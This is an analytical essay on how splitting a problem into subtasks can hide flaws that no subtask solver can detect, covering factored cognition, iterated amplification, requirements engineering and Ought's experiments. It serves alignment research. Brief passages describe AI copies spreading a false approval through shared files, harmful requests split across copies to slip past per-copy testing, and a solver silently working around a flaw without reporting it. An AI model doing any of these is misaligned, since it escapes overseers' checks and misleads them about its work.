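# Decomposition errors that no solver of an individual subtask can detect

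## What is a decomposition error?

A decomposition error is a flaw in how someone has divided a problem. It can make the overall answer wrong even when every part is solved correctly. Such errors can arise in any job too large for one person or machine, such as an engineering project, an audit or a scientific programme. They matter in AI safety because several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems, and for using AI systems to do research, depend on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

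A split, or decomposition, divides a problem into subtasks and includes a rule for combining their answers. A solver is the person or AI system that works on one subtask, and recombination turns the subtask answers into an answer to the whole problem. Large problems usually need their subtasks split again into smaller ones. The first split is the top-level split, and every later split depends on it.

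Some splits are exact, meaning that correct answers to the subtasks always combine into a correct answer to the whole task. Suppose a fixed rule σ shuffles 64 items, and the task is to find where item x ends up after 2k shuffles. One solver can find the position of x after k shuffles, and another can start from that position and work out k more. This split is exact because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used it to train a small model. They also sketched a split for a more ordinary question, which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The subtasks were to compare how useful the designs are, to compare their total costs, and to search each for risks. No equation guarantees that correct answers to these subtasks will identify the better design. Somebody has to judge whether the list covers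 what matters and decide how much each item should count.

### Three ways to get a wrong answer

When a problem is split into subtasks and the final answer is wrong, a solver may have got a subtask wrong, somebody may have combined correct answers badly, or the split itself may have left something out or rested on a false assumption. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) formally separated these failures in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* They studied language models that handle a long text in chunks. A planner divides the text and writes the instructions, workers read one chunk each, and a manager merges their answers.

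One of their examples is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. The obvious plan asks each worker for the second-smallest number in its own chunk. Suppose one worker receives 3, 8 and 12, and another receives 5, 9 and 20. They correctly return 8 and 9. The right answer for the whole list is 5, which neither worker has reported, so the manager cannot find it however carefully it reasons. Asking each worker for its two smallest numbers fixes the plan, because the manager then sees 3, 8, 5 and 9 and can pick out 5. The bad plan sometimes works by luck. If the chunks had been 3, 5, 12 and 8, 9, 20, the workers would have returned 5 and 9, and a manager who took the smaller number would have been right. A few successful trials therefore do not show that a split is sound.

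Xu and colleagues wrote the quality of the final answer, relative to the ideal answer, as a product of three ratios:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

The task ratio is the score that the best available combiner would reach from perfect worker outputs, divided by the score of the true answer. A perfect output is the best one that fits the format the plan allows. The aggregator ratio is the actual combiner's score divided by the best combiner's score, with both working from perfect outputs. The model ratio is the actual combiner's score from the workers' real outputs, divided by its score from perfect ones. If the task ratio is 0.6 and the other two are 1, the system reaches 60% of the true answer's score, and using better workers will not raise it.

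The formula does not settle every case. If a plan prescribes a poor rule for combining the answers, a combiner who follows it faithfully will go wrong. Xu and colleagues would count the loss under the aggregator, since a better combiner could have got a better result from the same answers. But whoever wrote the rule made the mistake while planning, and the rule is part of the split, so this is also a decomposition error. Errors that no combiner can fix are more serious, because the missing information never reaches the last step. The task ratio can also be hard to compute, because it requires a score for the true answer, which is available for a test with known solutions but usually not for a decision about whether a new AI system is safe.

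### An example: deciding whether to deploy an AI system

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Its safety team divides the question into three subtasks. One group tests whether the system answers honestly, another tests whether it refuses harmful requests, and a third searches for hidden goals. Each group works with one copy of the system. The rule for combining the results is to deploy the system if all three groups find nothing wrong.

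All three groups do their work correctly and find nothing wrong. The company then runs thousands of copies, which send each other messages and write to shared files, but nobody has asked how the copies behave together. One copy might misread an instruction and record in a shared file that a restricted action has approval. Other copies read the note, trust it and act on it. A user might also split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and send each to a different copy. Neither case requires any copy to lie, pursue a hidden goal or comply with a request it recognises as harmful. The decision to deploy would be wrong even though all three reports were accurate.

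In the same company, the honesty group would make a subtask error if it marked evasive answers as honest. A second group could find this error by repeating the tests. A recombination error would occur if the refusal group reported that the system refuses harmful requests in English, and the person writing the final decision read this as covering all languages. Someone could find this error by comparing the decision with the report. The missing question about groups of copies leaves no faulty report to correct.

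The gap can also be described as a false domain assumption, meaning a false belief about the world that must hold for the subtask answers to add up to the whole answer. The plan assumed that the behaviour of one copy alone predicts the behaviour of many copies together, and the three sets of tests could be run without anyone writing this down. Treating the gap as an omission suggests adding a fourth subtask that tests groups of copies, while treating it as a false assumption suggests another repair, which is to make the assumption true by deploying only isolated copies.

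### Factored cognition

In AI safety, factored cognition is the idea that small, separate pieces of thinking could add up to the solution of a hard problem. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a project to find out whether people "who don't know the big picture" can solve difficult problems through small contributions that need little context. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that you get its reply immediately. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the second layer holds 10,000 assistants, and nobody in the tree works for more than 15 minutes.

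The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an idealised version of this tree in 2016. In *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagined a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if Hugh could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that is recursive like the process it describes. Nobody can build an infinite tree, but HCH defines a target that a trained system might approximate.

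Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at such a target. Christiano and colleagues designed it to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly, such as managing the security of a large computer network. The method starts with a human expert and a weak AI model. The expert receives a question and asks the model a helpful subquestion, which the model answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the expert answers the original question, and the model trains to produce that answer without the intermediate steps. The slightly better model then helps the expert more in the next round, and the cycle repeats. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines the replies.

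If all goes well, the trained model approximates a very large team of copies of the expert. Christiano and colleagues tried the method only on five toy problems, including the shuffling task above, and a hand-written program split the tasks instead of a human. They noted that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### Why the subtasks need little context

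Ought wanted narrow subtasks partly for a practical reason. Training a machine to deliberate requires records of deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to have people work in explicit steps with little context. A model can then imitate the steps and, by repeating them many times, go further than any one person would. In a 2022 primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, Ought stressed supervision instead. A person who sees a language model's separate steps can check its reasoning rather than having to judge only the final answer.

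Christiano and colleagues also considered questions about material too long for the expert to read, such as what the main risks are in a hundred-page design document. They hoped the expert could divide such a question after looking at only small parts of the document, and keep dividing until each subquestion depended on a few isolated facts.

These are good reasons, but they make the result depend heavily on how the task is split. In an ordinary office, someone who knows the purpose of a piece of work may notice that the work does not serve it, and may say so. A solver who has only a narrow question has much less information for noticing this, so responsibility for completeness shifts to whoever wrote the question. If the top-level split omits a consideration, all later splits divide the other branches, and even a million solvers may give that consideration no attention.

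A sound decomposition can differ from a flawed one by a single subtask. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes how a person might divide the job of defending a collection of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering "how the previous two attacks might interact". Someone dividing the network by its equipment could easily omit the third subtask, because the first two already cover every machine. The company in the deployment example made much the same mistake when it tested single copies and never asked how they would interact.

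Iterated amplification is designed for tasks where no outside score is available, so the goal is present only in how the expert divides questions and combines the replies. An expert who habitually forgets a consideration will train the model on answers that ignore it, and no independent score will reveal the omission. Training also discards the tree of subquestions, and the finished model's direct answers don't show what the decomposition left out.

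Christiano and colleagues partly answered this kind of worry. They did not require the split to be efficient. The answers to the subquestions need only help somewhat, because a final copy of the model still works on the original question using those answers. The expert also chooses subquestions one at a time and can change course after an unexpected answer, so a person who sees the whole question may supply what the subtasks left out. This protection is strongest when the problem is small enough for that person to understand, and weaker for the very large problems the method is meant to solve.

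### Alignment research and its delegation

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and to find out whether they do. AI agents can take on some or all of the work of proposing ideas, running experiments and interpreting results. An agent that does this with little human help is an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model devised and tested ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, sharing findings in a common forum. Human researchers chose the problem and the scoring metric. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AARs work on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, from a list of ten that included deception and leaking private information. *Automated alignment is harder than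 you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger programme, in which people at first set the research directions and agents gradually take over more of that work. The programme's final product is an overall safety assessment, a combined judgement of how likely the next AI system is to be misaligned. Nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system directly, because that would mean letting it act where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and signals inside the model, and a person or an agent has to judge what the results jointly imply about the system.

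## Why can a subtask's solver miss a flaw in the split?

A solver can do a subtask perfectly and still have no way of knowing that the split is flawed. To explain why, we need a precise test for whether a split is sound. One comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a computer system must achieve and what its software must do to achieve it.

### The condition for a sound split

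*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, distinguishes three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines. A requirement (R) expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world. A specification (S) describes behaviour that programmers can build directly into a machine. Domain knowledge (K), which includes domain assumptions, describes how the world is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification is adequate if S and K together are enough to prove R, which *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) writes as S, K ⊢ R.

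The same form works when someone divides a goal into smaller goals. The requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde, in *Requirements Engineering*, writes it as {SubGoals, DomProps} ⊨ ParentGoal, where DomProps are properties of the world. For a split into n subtasks it becomes:

P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, D ⊨ G

Here P₁ means that the first solver has carried out the instructions for the first subtask, and so on up to Pₙ. Recombination counts as one of the subtasks. D stands for the domain assumptions and G for the goal. The sign ⊨ means that G is true in every situation where everything to its left is true. A split is sound if this implication holds, the domain assumptions are in fact true, and the statements on the left do not contradict each other.

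The test depends on the ban on contradictions. If the statements on the left can never all be true together, they can't be true while the goal is false, so the implication holds whatever the goal is. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) points out that without the consistency condition in Zave and Jackson's version, every inconsistent specification would count as a solution. For example, a plan that has one team keep a door locked at all times and another keep it open at all times would pass the test for any goal, even one unrelated to doors.

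Large problems need a chain of these implications. The lowest subtasks establish the goals just above them, and those goals establish higher ones, up to the top. If every subgoal is necessary, one unsound step anywhere breaks the whole argument. An error in the top-level split is therefore no more fatal than an error further down, where there are more splits. Dividing a problem into ten parts, each part into ten, and each of those into ten again takes 111 splits, only one of which is at the top. However, more work depends on the top-level split, and it is further from the people or AI systems doing that work.

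### Four ways to break it

A split can look complete but lack a part. Suppose the goal is that a train standing on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. A planner writes two subgoals: the signal eventually shows "go", and a train on the block with the signal at "go" eventually moves on. Van Lamsweerde describes a program that searches for exceptions, which are situations where all the subgoals and domain properties are true but the goal is false. In the train example, it found a case in which the train goes back to the preceding block instead of waiting for the signal. The missing subgoal is that the train stays where it is until it can move on.

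In *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) collected common ways of dividing a goal and proved each one complete, so that planners could find such gaps without a new proof each time. The train example fits a pattern called guard introduction. To get from a condition C to a target T through an intermediate condition D, a plan needs three subgoals: C eventually leads to D, C and D together eventually lead to T, and C remains true until T is reached. A planner who compares the two-part train plan with this pattern will notice that the third subgoal is missing. The method requires a pattern that matches the problem, and machine checks require the goals to be written in formal logic.

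A split can also include every necessary subtask but rest on a false assumption. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release exactly when the driver wants to set off. No sensor can detect that wish, so the engineers assume that drivers press the accelerator only when they want to set off, and always do so then. They also assume that engine speed rises when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator. They conclude that the brake should release when engine speed rises. The programmer's instruction is to set the brake variable to "off" when the engine variable is "up", which the programmer can do without a mistake. But on a hot day, the air conditioning starts, engine speed rises, and the brake releases even though the driver doesn't want to set off.

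The air conditioning in this story also works as its designers intended, so the fault can equally be called an interaction between two parts of the car. Van Lamsweerde uses the story to argue that engineers sometimes have to study things that seem to have nothing to do with their problem. Other interactions appear only in unusual conditions. Suppose one team designs a building's doors to lock when the power fails, to keep thieves out, and another designs them to open when there is a fire. The two designs are compatible on almost every day, but they contradict each other if a fire cuts the power. Van Lamsweerde calls this a divergence, meaning that the goals are consistent until some boundary condition holds. He considers it more common in requirements work than outright contradiction.

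In the remaining failure, the implication holds but someone has stated the goal wrongly, so the parts may add up to something nobody wants. Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully, but *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) points out that requirements engineering in Zave and Jackson's sense begins with a set of requirements. The formula can show that a specification meets R, but not that R is what the customer needed. Suppose the handbrake team had written "release the brake when engine speed rises" as its top goal. The program would have met that goal even on the hot day, and no check of the split against it would have found a fault.

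### Why a solver may see nothing wrong

The handbrake programmer did not overlook anything in the instructions. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as giving the implementer enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". The programmer should not have to think about drivers, hot weather or air conditioning. This is convenient, and subtasks in factored cognition are likewise meant to need little context. But it also means that the person who might have spotted the false assumption never sees it.

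Under a definition from computer science, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)* (2025) applies this definition to computers that have to reach agreement, and it applies equally to solvers. A solver does not know that a split is flawed if there is a possible situation in which the split is sound and the solver sees exactly the same instructions, inputs and test results. For the handbrake programmer, that situation is a car without air conditioning, where the instruction would be the same, word for word, and the plan would work.

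Greater skill in using the same information does not help. Any rule for raising an alarm can depend only on what the solver sees, so it gives the same result for the sound split and the flawed one. A fixed rule will therefore either raise a false alarm about the sound split or miss the flawed one, and tossing a coin makes an alarm equally likely for both. A solver may still suspect a flaw, perhaps because earlier plans by the same manager went wrong, but nothing in the subtask will make that suspicion stronger when the split is flawed.

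More time may not help solvers find a flaw in the split. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) studied what separate computers can know when each has only local information. They called an assumption internally consistent with the computers' knowledge, roughly, if nothing the computers will ever encounter contradicts it. The assumption that the split is sound can meet this definition even when it is false, so solvers can work for years without finding the flaw.

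The argument depends on how much counts as "what the solver sees". For Halpern and Moses, an agent's knowledge depends on both its initial information and what it has observed since. A programmer who has heard an engine speed up when the air conditioning comes on already knows the fact that makes the plan fail, as does a language model that has read car manuals in training. But the solver still has to learn that the plan uses engine speed to infer the driver's wishes, and the instruction about two variables doesn't mention this. A solver given a narrow subtask may therefore miss a flaw despite knowing every fact needed to recognise it, apart from the plan itself.

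### Who could find the flaw

Halpern and Moses distinguished several ways a group can know something. Two of them help sort decomposition errors by who could find them. A third case covers flaws that the group knows about in neither way.

A flaw is easiest to catch when at least one solver knows about it. That solver only has to report it, and somebody has to listen. A harder case is what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge, where no member of the group need know the fact, but someone who knew everything the members know would know it too. Their example is a deadlock, in which computers wait for each other and none can proceed. Each computer may know only that it is waiting, but an algorithm can detect the deadlock by combining these separate facts. In the hardest case, even the solvers' combined knowledge does not reveal the flaw, and someone has to bring in a fact from outside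 the split.

Suppose solver A writes a program that saves dates, and solver B writes a program that reads them. The instructions do not say whether the day or the month comes first, so each solver chooses an order and knows only its own choice. Let the bits a and b be the choices of A and B, with 0 for day first and 1 for month first. The split is flawed exactly when a and b differ, because the instructions have then allowed two correct programs that do not work together.

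| a | b | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sound |
| 0 | 1 | flawed |
| 1 | 0 | flawed |
| 1 | 1 | sound |

If each solver picks its bit at random, all four rows are equally likely. If solver A holds 0, it could be in the first row or the second, and exactly one of those is flawed. The chance of a flaw is still one half, as it was before A looked at its bit. The same is true if A holds 1, and for B. One solver's bit therefore gives no information about whether the split is flawed, but the two bits together determine it.

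The example is extreme because the bits are independent. If solver A knows that nine in ten programmers put the day first, then holding a 1 means a 90% chance of a mismatch, and A has good reason to ask. Shared habits and common knowledge of a trade can therefore give a solver some warning of a flaw, though only a comparison would prove it.

Comparing the solvers' reports can reveal a flaw in the split only if the reports contain the relevant facts. If A and B both report "finished, all tests passed", a manager who reads both learns nothing about the dates. Each report needs only one more bit, for the date order the solver used, but neither solver has a reason to include it unless someone has realised that date order matters. Collecting reports therefore does less than pooling knowledge, which by Halpern and Moses's definition includes everything that each member knows.

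They also noted that if computers base their knowledge on the contents of a common memory, these kinds of group knowledge no longer differ, because every member knows whatever the group could work out together. This holds for idealised agents that draw every conclusion from what they can read. Real solvers with a shared notebook, such as the Claude copies with their common forum, come closer to this ideal than solvers working separately, but they still have to write down the relevant facts and read them.

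Even a perfect shared memory contains only what someone has put into it. Suppose A and B compare notes and find that both write dates with the day first. The customer's old records, which neither solver has seen, put the month first, so the combined system will misread them even though all the reports agree. Someone has to open the records to find the error. Similarly, the company that tested single copies of an AI system before deploying thousands had not run the copies together. Its three groups could therefore have read all of each other's notes without learning how the copies behave together.

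Some flaws can be found by comparing the plan with the goal, without any new observation. If the goal is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, a plan might tell each worker to return the second-smallest number in one chunk. A worker who sees only this instruction cannot tell that the plan is bad, because the same instruction would be fine if the goal were to compare the chunks. A manager who knows both the goal and the workers' instructions can see, before any worker starts, that the two smallest numbers might be in different chunks. In that case no worker would report the second-smallest number in the list, so the instruction has to change.

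### When no solver can improve the result alone

Solvers who share a goal and all the relevant information can still produce a poor joint result if each may change only one part. Team theory, a branch of mathematics about cooperative decisions, studies this problem. The economists Radner and Marschak (1955) helped found it with *Team Decision Problems*. The theory defines a team as a group whose members all receive the same reward but may have different information, and who each control only some of the decisions. Because the reward is shared, selfishness can't explain a team's failures.

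Suppose two solvers each choose 0 or 1, perhaps an old method or a new one. The table gives the payoff to the team.

| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 0** | 3 | 0 |
| **A chooses 1** | 0 | 5 |

At (0,0) the team gets 3. If either A or B switches to 1 alone, the payoff falls to 0, so each solver can truthfully report that switching is worse. But if both switched, the team would get 5. The pair (0,0) is person-by-person optimal, which means that no member can improve the team's result while the others keep their choices. The pair (1,1) is both person-by-person optimal and team-optimal, which means that no other combination of choices gives the team a better result. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, note that every team-optimal solution is person-by-person optimal but that the reverse need not hold.

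Solvers can get stuck at (0,0) even when they know the whole table. Solver A may see that (1,1) is better and still hesitate, because the team gets 0 if A switches alone. If B will choose 1 with probability p, choosing 1 gives the team 5p on average and choosing 0 gives it 3(1 − p), so A should switch only if p is greater than 3/8. The solvers could settle this in one conversation. But if the split has each solver improve one part while holding the other fixed, neither is responsible for proposing that both change. Departments of a large organisation can get stuck at a poor joint solution in the same way.

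Solvers who learn only from their own trials can miss a better combination of choices. Solver A tries options 0 and 1 while B stays at 0, and gets payoffs of 3 and 0. Solver B tries both options while A stays at 0, and gets the same payoffs. The payoff for (1,1) is 5, but even their pooled results would be the same if it were 1, because neither subtask includes a trial of that combination. With ten solvers and two options each, there are 1,023 alternatives to the current combination, and only ten of them change a single choice.

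The problem disappears under some conditions. According to de Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, Radner showed that a person-by-person optimal strategy is also the best team strategy if the decisions vary continuously and the cost is a smooth, convex function of them (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). For example, the cost 2(x − y)² + (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² penalises two solvers, who choose x and y, for disagreeing and for staying away from 1. At x = 0, y = 0 the cost is 2. If x can take any value, the first solver can lower the cost alone by moving to 1/3. The second solver's best reply is then 5/9, and by taking turns they approach (1,1), where the cost is 0.

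If the same solvers may choose only 0 or 1, they are stuck at (0,0). If either one switches alone, the cost rises from 2 to 3, although it would fall to 0 if both switched. De Waal and van Schuppen were interested in such cases because a computer in a network must either run a job itself or send it elsewhere. Many choices that divide a project are similarly all-or-nothing, such as which file format to use or which theory to build on. Local improvement is therefore safer for adjusting a budget than for choosing a framework.

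### What a solver can notice

Solvers can detect some flaws in a split, such as a subtask that is impossible for the solver who receives it. Van Lamsweerde's rule is that an agent can take sole responsibility for a goal only if it can monitor the things the goal depends on and control the things it must change. If the handbrake programmer had been told to "release the brake when the driver wants to set off", the programmer could have replied that no sensor measures what drivers want. A solver can also see when a subtask contradicts itself, for instance by requiring a door to be both open and locked during a power cut. If those two demands go to different solvers, both may miss the conflict.

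Whether a solver can detect a flaw can also depend on which examples it receives. Suppose solver A's program saves Christmas Day as 25/12, and solver B tests a month-first reader on that file. B's program will read the month as 25, and B will know that something is wrong. But if every date in the file falls within the first twelve days of a month, all the entries will look valid and B will not notice the flaw.

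A solver who notices a problem may also work around it without reporting it. A helpful programmer told to detect what the driver wants might decide that engine speed is close enough and use that instead. The subtask can now be done, but the plan depends on the assumption that engine speed rises only when the driver wants to set off. Van Lamsweerde treats such substitutions as a legitimate and standard step, in which engineers replace something a machine cannot measure with something it can and write down the statement that links the two. If the solver makes the substitution without telling anyone, the plan omits that statement and nobody will check it.

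Writing assumptions down also lets more people find a flaw. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) recommends making them explicit so that engineers can check them with the people responsible for the sensors and other devices. This can also help the solvers. If the handbrake programmer's instructions include the line "engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator", anyone who has driven with the air conditioning on could object that it can raise engine speed too. The instruction alone looked normal because it had harmless explanations, and the added line rules them out.

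Wider context gives each solver more to read, and a person or model with limited time may do the subtask less well. Some context only tells a solver what to ask. If solver A learns that B's program will read the saved dates, A still does not know which order B has chosen, but does know that the order matters and whom to ask about it. Whether any solver can detect a particular flaw therefore depends on what the solvers are shown and whom they may consult, and a manager can sometimes make the flaw detectable by adding one sentence to the instructions.

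## What did Ought's experiments with people find?

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments that limited what solvers could see and whom they could ask. Each participant had only a few minutes or could read only a few hundred characters, and Ought observed whether a group of them could still solve problems that need a wider view. The experiments tested factored cognition directly on people, so they are a natural place to look for support for the claim that a bad top-level split is usually what limits such groups.

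### Relay

Ben Goldhaber ran the Relay experiment for Ought from September to November 2018. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple example is finding the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. New players then took over the notes and code in turn, for ten minutes each, until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

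The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four. This result may understate what a relay can do, because most of the chains were short. Ought counted 281 turns, or about 47 hours of work, an average of seven turns or 70 minutes per puzzle. The organisers had expected a relay to be much slower than one person, so many chains may have ended before they had a fair chance. The scoring was also all-or-nothing. On a puzzle called A Scoop of Blancmange, players reached an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, and it still counted as unsolved.

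The longest chain had 41 players and failed too. Their puzzle was to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program recorded which digits had appeared in a number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. This bug survived to the last player and probably contributed to the failure. It was an ordinary mistake rather than a decomposition error, since the same plan might have produced the right answer with that line corrected. But splitting the work into ten-minute turns made the bug harder to find, because each new player had to understand a large program before checking it.

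Ought gave the Relay players a time limit but no top-level split, and left them to decide what to pass on, because it wanted to see which strategies they would invent. The quality of the handover seems to have mattered a lot. On a puzzle about primes, one player found a note that the program needed a fast test for prime numbers, a ten-minute job that required no understanding of the rest. In a few other cases, the same player spent a whole turn reading the puzzle and the notes on what others had tried. Players who did well tended to spend part of their turn preparing the next one, by restating the puzzle more simply or writing tests for the finished parts.

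These stories suggest that a well-chosen subtask helps, but they don't show how often a badly chosen one caused a failure. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even without the relay, which Ought said made it "more difficult to say whether failures are due to decomposition". Most players were also new to the format and usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to reach the answer themselves and started helping the next person. Nobody ran a controlled comparison with people working alone. A critic of factored cognition later treated Relay as proof that people divide problems badly, but the solution rate alone doesn't show whether a failure came from a bad plan, a weak programmer, a bug or a chain that stopped too soon.

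### Mosaic and the move to judging answers

Ought's other app, Mosaic, imposed the tree structure that Relay lacked. A participant saw only one question from the tree and could answer it or pass subquestions to other people. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people used the app in seven one-hour sessions, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work and finished only a few of the questions. One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but with Mosaic it took at least one to two hours, so the sessions were too short. Ought thought that the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

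To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information who could answer some subquestions directly. It used them to skip the parts of a tree that everybody already expected to work. Ought could also have used oracles to locate errors. If they answer every subquestion correctly and the group still gets the main question wrong, the cause must be the split or the recombination. The task ratio of Xu and colleagues is based on the same idea.

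In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants divide the job of producing an answer, such as a list of all the nouns in a sentence, to having them divide the job of judging answers, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question about nouns. Ought gave several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a completed sudoku. Where experts or trained AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability out of small steps. Producing an answer of any interesting complexity had also required extremely large trees. Ought could have let oracles fill in most of a tree and let opponents choose which parts to expand by looking for places where the division failed, but that would already have been close to dividing the evaluation. In training, a record of people producing an answer in steps gives an AI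 system something to imitate but no measure of how bad an imperfect imitation is, whereas a judgement between two answers can serve directly as a reward.

In the new experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a text, such as what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it gave the answers. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started the game again with a new judge, who chose between the experts' two answers to it. This continued until a judge could choose without asking another question.

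In a 2019 talk, Ought's president, Andreas Stuhlmüller, walked through an example based on a text about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. One expert answers that the project had fundamental problems and would not have worked, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge asks for the best argument and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* showed that a pykrete boat is possible. The judge then asks how strong this argument is, which leads to the question of whether the programme's team doubted that the method would work at scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quotes a passage in which the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. A judge can pick the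 better answer to this last question without knowing anything else about the project.

Such a tree could also go wrong with no mistake in any of its lower parts. A judge who asked only whether anyone had built a pykrete boat would correctly be told yes, and might then side with the wrong expert. The right decision depends on somebody thinking to ask about scale. The honest expert can help with that in this design, because the expert has the whole text. The judges were therefore less isolated than the handbrake programmer, who had nobody to point out the air conditioning.

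Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of choosing questions just by trying to win, but they mostly did not. Their strategies tended to fit the rules of the game and the peculiarities of album reviews, while Ought wanted strategies that would work for open-ended questions in general. Its own staff also found such strategies hard to devise. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem for concentrated periods, and that a background in probability and logic would help them. One proposal was that the judge always ask the experts for a procedure for comparing the two answers, and then follow it. Another was that the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in advance. Ought considered none of the proposals sufficient on its own.

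This is the best evidence in the Mosaic work that dividing a question well is hard. It isn't specific to the top-level split, because judges need a strategy for asking questions at every level of the tree, and it doesn't show that poor questions did more damage than poor answers. Ought also found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text and picked the wrong answer, and it began giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote.

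Some games never reached a result. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments over more than two months and asked 42 subquestions without answering the main one. An unfinished tree does not show whether the question was split soundly, since every judge may have divided it sensibly but at too great a length. Ought responded with a version in which the two experts agree to explore only one path through the tree and concede the rest to each other. This shortens the game, but it cannot test for a subquestion that nobody thought to ask, because the experts can only follow branches that exist.

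In June 2019, Stuhlmüller hoped to have "relatively conclusive evidence" within about a year on whether the method could work, at least for limited sets of questions. By October, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week, and Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In Ought's next experiment, the judges no longer chose the questions. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. In either case, the expert then built a small tree of support, with the claim at the top, a few subclaims under it, and short quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges did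 not see the review, and they saw one step without the others.

Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was. The design fits the condition for a sound split, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, D ⊨ G, if the subclaims are P₁ to Pₙ and the main claim is G. Judges of the main claim checked the implication, and the other judges checked the premises P₁ to Pₙ. Of Ought's designs, this one came closest to testing the split separately from the work on the subtasks.

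At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and called the step valid if the result was above a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, so with a threshold of 50% that step would fail. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if every step in its tree is judged valid. This rule can reject a false claim because of a single bad step, but it also rejects a true claim if the judges wrongly fail any step. If a tree has four sound steps and the judges pass each with probability 0.9, independently, the whole tree passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Ought accepted this risk because it cared most about not approving false claims.

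The analysis used 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Ought compared three versions of each tree. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 the claim with quotations, and at depth 2 one step of the full tree with subclaims. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more trees.

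| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (2 of 2) | 8% (2 of 25) | 55% (28 of 51) |
| 1 | 82% (9 of 11) | 36% (9 of 25) | 65% (33 of 51) |
| 2 | 91% (10 of 11) | 42% (10 of 24) | 69% (34 of 49) |

Showing judges some evidence seems to have helped, but only modestly, since rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. It is even less certain that adding subclaims helped. Depth-2 judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than depth-1 judges, and Ought did not consider the difference established. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, up to 400 characters of subclaims compared with 200 characters of quotations at depth 1, and this alone could explain so small a difference.

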